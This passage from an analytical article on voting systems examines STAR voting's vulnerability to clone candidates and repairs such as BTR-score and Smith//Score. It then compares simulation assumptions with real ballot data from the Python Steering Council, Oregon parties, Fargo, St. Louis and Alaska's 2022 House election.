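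Two nominees also have to share limited campaign money and public attention. Parties hold primaries to choose a single nominee even where clones do no harm, as Berker and colleagues discuss, so removing the penalty for running two candidates doesn't mean parties will run two. An open race could still produce pairs of clones without planning, when two similar politicians both decide to stand.

The incentive would be most worrying if only one party used the tactic. If every party ran two identical candidates and voters kept their scores the same, the highest-scoring party's two candidates would always be the finalists, so STAR would elect the same party as score voting.

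### Repairs that compare more candidates

STAR is open to this tactic because it holds only one head-to-head contest. BTR-score, a fix proposed by hiveism, keeps the 0-to-5 ballot but holds a series of these contests. Officials rank the candidates by total score, compare the bottom two head to head and eliminate the loser. The winner then faces the next candidate up, and so on until one is left.

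In the example with A2, B beats C by 55 to 0, then beats A2 and A, each by 55 to 45. B wins with or without the clone. The idea adapts a ranked-ballot method that Rob LeGrand proposed in 2002, according to Electowiki's *Bottom-Two-Runoff IRV*. LeGrand's version picks the bottom two by first preferences instead of scores.

BTR-score always elects a member of the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that candidate. hiveism's proof is that a member of the set can lose only to another member, so one of them always survives to meet any remaining outsider and beats it.

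Electowiki's *Smith//Score* describes a method in which officials use the ballots to compare every pair of candidates, eliminate everyone outside the Smith set and elect the remaining candidate with the highest total score. Smith//Score also elects B in the example. Even the Equal Vote Coalition, STAR's main campaign group, calls it a great option for five-star ballots in *Condorcet Voting*, and says that the best Condorcet methods nearly always elect the same winner.

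hiveism says that the two repairs give the same result unless there is a cycle of four or more candidates, which is exceedingly rare. Clones make such cycles easier to create, however. Suppose three equal groups of voters score G, H and M as follows, and a much less popular clone of G, called G2, also runs:

| Group | G | G2 | H | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
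| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total, per voter in each group | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

G beats H, H beats M and M beats G, each by two groups to one. Without G2, BTR-score first eliminates M, who loses to H, and then elects G, who beats H. With G2, H is eliminated first after losing to G2, then G2 loses to M, and M beats G to win. The clone makes its own camp lose, which can't happen under STAR on fixed ballots. Smith//Score still elects G, because all four candidates are in the Smith set and G has the highest total. Under Smith//Score an exact clone can't change which camp wins, apart from ties, because it has the same total and head-to-head results as the original.

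Both methods can also lower voter satisfaction. They elect B in the example whether the 45 were sincere or exaggerating, so if the 45 were sincere, they give up the 1.15 points per voter that A would have provided. Smith//Score's narrow lead over STAR in John Huang's simulations came from spatial models, which favour head-to-head comparisons. hiveism notes that nobody has included BTR-score in the simulations.

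Electowiki suggests a compromise that elects the candidate with the highest total instead of the Smith//Score winner if that candidate has, for example, at least 30 percent more points. A's 390 points are 42 percent more than B's 275, so this rule would elect A. A's party would no longer need a clone, but only because an exaggerating minority would win with a single candidate.

Comparing more pairs also creates new opportunities for burial. In the earlier burial example, B wins under STAR and both repairs. To defeat B under STAR, 19 of A's 45 supporters had to give C four stars. Under Smith//Score, it takes 26 of them, but each takes a much smaller risk, because they need to give C only one star and B none. C then beats B by 51 to 49, B beats A and A beats C, and A wins this cycle with the highest total. BTR-score gives the same result.

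The repairs can also allow a spoiler where STAR does not. In one of Electowiki's examples, converted to the 0-to-5 scale, 26 voters score T 5, U 4 and V 0, 25 score U 5 and the others 0, and 49 score V 5 and the others 0. T beats U by 26 to 25, U beats V by 51 to 49, and V beats T by 49 to 26. V has the most points, with 245 to U's 229 and T's 130, and wins under both Smith//Score and BTR-score. STAR sends V and U to the runoff and elects U. Without T, U would win under all three methods, so T spoils the election for U under the repairs.

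The practical objections are weaker. A reader of hiveism's article argued that BTR-score would take longer to count and recount, and would offer more chances for error. But under STAR, officials don't know the finalists until they have added up all the scores, so local counting offices that want to report only once already have to report a head-to-head count for every pair, as Shentrup proposed in 2014. With six candidates, that means 15 pairs under any of the three methods. The central count then needs one comparison under STAR and five under BTR-score. The larger difficulty is explaining the rules to voters, particularly what happens in a cycle.

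### The simulation that is missing

No published simulation appears to add deliberate clones to STAR elections and measure the effect on voter satisfaction. Green-Armytage's simulations of candidates who enter or leave a race predate STAR. Wolk and colleagues draw candidates from the same clusters as voters, so similar candidates sometimes appear by chance. Their results stayed broadly the same with as many as 12 candidates, which is mildly reassuring about accidental clones. But a party would add a clone when it expected to benefit, and the paper's measure of strategic incentives, PVSI, covers only voters' tactics.

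If every candidate has an identical twin and voters keep their scores, STAR's VSE equals that of score voting. In Weber's random society with three original candidates, STAR's VSE would rise from 85.4 to 91.1 percent. In the clustered model Quinn used in 2017, it would fall, because STAR did better than score voting there with sincere voters. Whether clones damage STAR therefore depends partly on whether its runoff improves on score voting, which was already disputed.

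Near-clones and selective nominations need a new test, which could work as follows:

1. Generate electorates under impartial culture, a spatial model and a clustered model, and find the STAR and score winners without clones.
2. Give the score leader's party a second candidate, and vary how far that candidate's positions and popularity differ from the leader's.
3. Compare parties that always run a pair with parties that do so only when a noisy poll shows them winning on score and losing the runoff. Also test what happens when every party can run a pair.
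4. Have voters score the new field sincerely, then with one side exaggerating, then with the other side cutting its opponents' scores in response.
5. Measure VSE for STAR, score voting, Smith//Score and BTR-score, and record how often the clone changes the winning camp.

The test would need to keep the benchmarks from the original field. In the example with sincere voters, electing B has an efficiency of 32 percent when A, B and C run. Adding A2 raises the average candidate's total from about 222 to 252.5, which lowers the efficiency of electing B to 16 percent even though voters are as satisfied with B as before. Without fixed benchmarks, this change in scale could look like harm done by clones.

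## How people fill in these ballots in practice

Every simulation result so far depends on assumptions about how voters fill in their ballots. Real approval elections are rare and STAR elections are rarer, but a few have records detailed enough to check those assumptions.

### Python's first STAR election

The core developers of the Python programming language elect a five-member Steering Council every year. In 2025 they switched from approval voting to STAR. Durbin (2025) reports in *PEP 8107*, the official record, that 74 of the 106 eligible developers voted to fill the five seats from six candidates. The count repeats the STAR procedure for each seat, removing each winner before the next round.

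The ballot instructions told voters to give their favourite 5 and their least favourite 0. *Analyzing the 2025 SC election*, a forum post on the anonymous ballots, reports that 49 voters (66 percent) used the full span from 0 to 5. Eight voters gave every candidate at least a 3, with only one or two stars between their highest and lowest scores. The post suggests that they liked all the candidates and felt uncomfortable giving anyone a 0. A voter who gives only 4s and 5s still has a full vote in the runoff, but can change the gap between two candidates' totals by only one star instead of five.

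The number of different scores on each ballot shows how finely people graded. For comparison, the right-hand column gives the figures expected if voters in Weber's random society are sincere and normalise their scores.

| Different scores used | Python ballots | Sincere voters, random society |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 (16%) | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9 (12%) | 10% |
| 4 | 22 (30%) | 48% |
| 5 | 16 (22%) | 38% |
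| 6 | 15 (20%) | 4% |

The Python voters used an average of 4.2 different scores per ballot, close to the 4.4 in the random society, but they varied much more. Fifteen gave all six candidates different scores, as the voter in *How to vote under STAR* had planned to do, which is about five times the expected share. Twelve used only two scores. Three of those ballots had scores only one star apart, so at most nine voters cast the 5-and-0 ballot that suits a strategic score voter. The post's author thought some of these were sincere votes against one or two people.

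The head-to-head counts in the post support the same conclusion. On average, a ballot gave different scores to the two candidates in 12.2 of the 15 possible pairs. A ballot that uses only two scores can do this for at most nine.

These are the graded ballots that STAR's supporters say the runoff encourages. They don't show that the runoff caused the grading, because nobody asked the same voters to fill in plain score ballots. The instructions may have influenced the grading, and so may the post's author, who had promoted STAR to this group for years. *[POLL] How did you like the SC 2025 election?* calls the respondents "an unusual sample of voters" and says that the group's elections are very rarely contentious.

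The contest also gave voters little reason for strategy, since only one candidate could lose. The higher-scoring finalist won each of the five runoffs, so score voting would have elected the same people. Approval voting would have too if all voters had approved every candidate they scored at or above the same number of stars, whatever that number was.

The campaign site STAR Voting reports that 87 percent of 30 developers polled preferred the STAR ballot to approval voting and 10 percent had no preference. An approval voting supporter pointed out in the poll discussion that this did not measure the quality of the results, although a ballot that people enjoy may raise turnout.

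The current Steering Council election is a harder test. It has nine candidates for the five seats, only two of whom have served before (van Kemenade 2026, *Steering Council election*), which allows 126 possible councils instead of six. Voting runs from 2 to 16 December 2026, so there are no results yet (Larson 2026, *PEP 8108*).

### STAR ballots in Oregon

According to STAR Voting, two Oregon parties used STAR in 2020, the Independent Party for its primary and the Democratic Party to choose delegates to the national convention. STAR Voting's *Independent Party Primary* (2020) lists results in which the top two candidates' shares total less than 100 percent, by an amount that varies by race. Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 55 to 39 percent in the presidential poll, Chris Henry won the state treasurer's race by 44 to 40, and Kim Thatcher won the secretary of state's race by 36 to 34.

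If these are shares of all ballots in the runoff, the remaining 6, 16 and 30 percent scored both finalists equally. Voters would then have scored the finalists differently far more often in the presidential race than in races for less prominent offices. In the Python election, between 7 and 26 percent of voters had no preference in each runoff.

Some voters also seem to score only one candidate because they know little about the others. *AFM Musicians Union Local 99 General Election* describes a 2025 STAR election in a Portland-area union, where 135 of about 460 eligible members returned ballots. Five candidates ran for two seats, but only one of the three incumbents campaigned, and a number of members scored that candidate alone. The runoff for the second seat ended in a tie, and the finalist with one more star won.

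The STAR Voting site argues that, in general, such "bullet voting" depends more on who is running than on the voting method. It notes that bullet voting averages 32 percent in ranked elections, and that many of them had a higher rate than the Independent Party's primary. The site campaigns for STAR, but its argument fits the union's experience. A real voter who has heard of only one candidate casts the same ballot as a simulated voter who supports only one for strategic reasons.

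### How many candidates do approval voters approve?

Approval ballots from public elections are easier to find. *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) gives the average number of approvals per voter in Fargo, North Dakota, and in the St. Louis primaries, which send two candidates to a later vote. The table adds the Python Software Foundation's 2025 board election, using the totals in *2025 Board election results* and the 683 ballots counted in *Analyzing the 2025 Board election*.

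The last two columns show how simulated voters in the random society would vote under the above-average rule and under Quinn's BulletyApproval60 mixture, in which 60 percent of voters approve only their favourite.

| Election | Candidates | Places | Actual approvals | Above-average rule | 60 percent favourite only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis aldermen, 2021 (six races) | 3 | 2 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
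| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| St. Louis alderman, 2021 (one race) | 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 7 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Fargo commission, 2022 | 15 | 2 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Python Software Foundation board, 2025 | 13 | 4 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

In every row, voters approved fewer candidates than the above-average rule predicts, and Quinn's mixture comes closer to the actual number. In the three-candidate St. Louis races, voters approved an average of 1.2 candidates, so at least 80 percent of them approved only one, assuming everyone approved someone.

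The averages don't show why voters fill in their ballots as they do, because a strategic voter whose favourite leads the polls and a sincere voter who likes only one candidate both approve just one.

The Python board ballots also allow a rough check for organised voting. The 683 ballots contained 338 different patterns. The largest group of identical ballots came from the 23 voters who approved all 13 candidates, which had no effect on the result. The second-largest group, of 15, approved the top three finishers and one candidate who missed a seat. The analyst thought these voters were probably friends who had discussed how to vote. The group is far smaller than the factions that act together in simulations of one-sided strategy, although an organised group could also hide by varying its ballots.

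### Alaska's 2022 race under other rules

Clelland mainly set out to recount an election whose result may well have depended on the voting method. In August 2022, Alaska filled a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives by instant-runoff voting. The Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin. But according to the ballots, Begich would have won head to head against either rival, with 61.4 percent of the vote against Palin and 52.5 percent against Peltola.

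To turn the rankings into other types of ballot, Clelland assumed that the 56,309 voters who ranked one candidate would support only that person. The other 132,273 would give their first choice full support and their third choice none. They might or might not approve their second choice, and under STAR they would give that candidate one to four stars.

| Candidate | First choices | Possible approvals | Possible stars |
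|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 75,799–94,918 | 398,114–455,471 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 58,973–90,671 | 326,563–421,657 |
| Begich | 53,810 | 53,810–135,266 | 350,506–594,874 |

Under approval voting, any of the three candidates could have won, though Palin only if second choices had split very unevenly. If every group had approved its second choice at the same rate, Begich would have needed that rate to be above 35 percent. Clelland puts the threshold at 1.36 approvals per ballot and thinks Peltola would more likely have won, because voters in Fargo and St. Louis approved so few candidates. But that average applies only to voters who ranked all three candidates. With single-choice ballots included, the threshold is about 1.25, just above the 1.1 to 1.2 approvals per ballot in the three-candidate St. Louis races. The result would therefore have been closer to a toss-up than Clelland's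 comparison suggests.

The winner would depend on which of the two approval cutoffs from the simulations voters used. If voters' opinions of their second choice are spread evenly between their opinions of the first and the third, half of them approve the second choice under the above-average rule, and Begich wins. Under Wolk and colleagues' 40 percent cutoff, a quarter approve the second choice, and Peltola wins.

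Clelland concludes that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR. Even if every second choice got just one star, he would have outscored Palin and then beaten Peltola in the runoff. Peltola's best chance was for Palin to reach the runoff instead. If the voters who ranked Begich second gave him only one star each, Palin would have needed an average of about 1.8 stars from the voters who ranked her second.

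Score voting, which Clelland didn't model, falls between the two. On the same assumptions, Begich wins if voters give their second choices more than about 1.8 stars on average, and Peltola wins otherwise.

The STAR result depends heavily on the one-star minimum. Begich led Peltola head-to-head by 8,408 votes, a lead that relied on the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked him second. If more than about 28 percent of voters had given their second choice a 0, too many of those votes would have become "no preference" and Peltola would have won the runoff. About one in six Python voters used only two scores, while most St. Louis voters supported a single candidate. Whether Alaskans would have voted more like the Python group or the St. Louis group is a guess.

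Because the rankings don't record strength of feeling, the recount can't say whose victory would have satisfied voters most.

### Do voters desert their favourites?

A survey during the 2016 presidential race suggests that people see without instruction that withholding full support from a favourite never helps under score or approval voting. The Center for Election Science asked respondents to rate nine possible presidents from 0 to 5, regardless of their chances of winning, and compared these ratings with the same people's ballots under several voting methods. *Honest Voters Had a Clear Preference in 2016* (IVN, 2017), a republished account by the centre, reports that no respondent withheld full support from an honest favourite under approval or score voting. Some did under plurality and, to the researchers' surprise, even more did under instant-runoff voting.

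The survey had no real stakes, and the centre campaigns for approval voting. The survey's comparison also covers only favourites. Voters who always give their favourite a 5 may still lower a well-liked rival to 0, which is the behaviour that matters most for score voting.

Alaska's elections were a further sign that voters are slow to abandon a favourite. The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, after Begich's supporters had seen Peltola, a Democrat, win a seat that Begich could have taken. Clelland reports that Republicans didn't move their first choices from Palin to Begich, who again finished behind her. By then Peltola would have beaten either Republican head to head, so switching wouldn't have helped, but voters couldn't have known that in advance.

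Laboratory experiments can measure satisfaction more directly, because researchers can pay participants different amounts for each possible winner and so know their utilities. Butler and Lin (2020), in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System*, cite one such experiment, a 2015 study by Bassi with students at New York University. It suggested that plurality was harder to manipulate and more socially efficient than approval voting, the opposite of what the simulations found. A small group of students differs from a large electorate, in which a single ballot almost never matters, but the result is a reason not to take approval voting's lead over plurality for granted.

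### How many voters are strategic?

*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023), a simulation study of which voters candidates need to please, gathers estimates of how many voters are strategic. Eggers and Vivyan (2020) found that about 35 percent of British voters were, and Kawai and Watanabe (2013) put the share in Japan at 63 to 85 percent. The Japanese range includes Smith's threshold of about 75 percent, above which a separate runoff improved on plain score voting.

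Both estimates describe plurality elections and may not carry over to other methods. Approval voting may tempt more people to vote strategically, because they only have to decide where to stop approving, while a strategic plurality voter may have to abandon a favourite. STAR may tempt fewer, because in Wolk and colleagues' simulations strategy benefited voters far less under STAR than it did under plurality.

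Strategy also changes fewer ballots than the share of strategic voters suggests, because a strategic plurality voter whose favourite is a front-runner votes for that favourite, just as a sincere voter would.

Ogren writes that there is almost no research on strategic voting under approval voting and STAR outside the laboratory, and cites Dellis and Kröger (2023) as an example of the laboratory work. Two-round elections are a useful parallel because voters sometimes have a reason to help a weak candidate into the second round, much as with burial under STAR. Ogren cites two studies that found substantial strategic voting in such elections, but no significant number of voters using this tactic. People apparently learn simple strategies more easily than ones that require predicting two rounds.

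### Which simulated voters look most real?

The Python ballots look more like sincere scoring than like either STAR strategy in the simulations. Quinn's 2017 strategic voters push the front-runners to opposite ends of the scale, and a voter who fully followed Wolk and colleagues' "honest inflation" would never give a 2 or a 3. In the Python election, 116 of the 444 scores, or 26 percent, were 2s or 3s, almost the same as the 27 percent expected from sincere voters in the random society. The main departure from the sincere model is that a third of voters didn't use the whole scale.

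Ogren's sincere STAR voters also sometimes leave the bottom of the scale unused, when they like one candidate much more than the others and rate the others about equally. But with six candidates, their highest and lowest scores always differ by at least three stars, so the model can't produce the eight Python ballots with smaller gaps. A more realistic model would include some voters who score on a fixed scale of their own.

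For score voting, the survey supports the assumption that voters give their favourite the maximum, but it doesn't show how many would exaggerate their scores for the other candidates. The Python ballots can't show this either, because the runoff gave those voters a reason to give candidates different scores, and score voting has no runoff.

For approval voting, the evidence supports Quinn's mixture over the above-average rule, and the difference is large enough to change which method does better. In the random society with three candidates, approval voting beats STAR if everyone follows the above-average rule but loses to STAR under the mixture.
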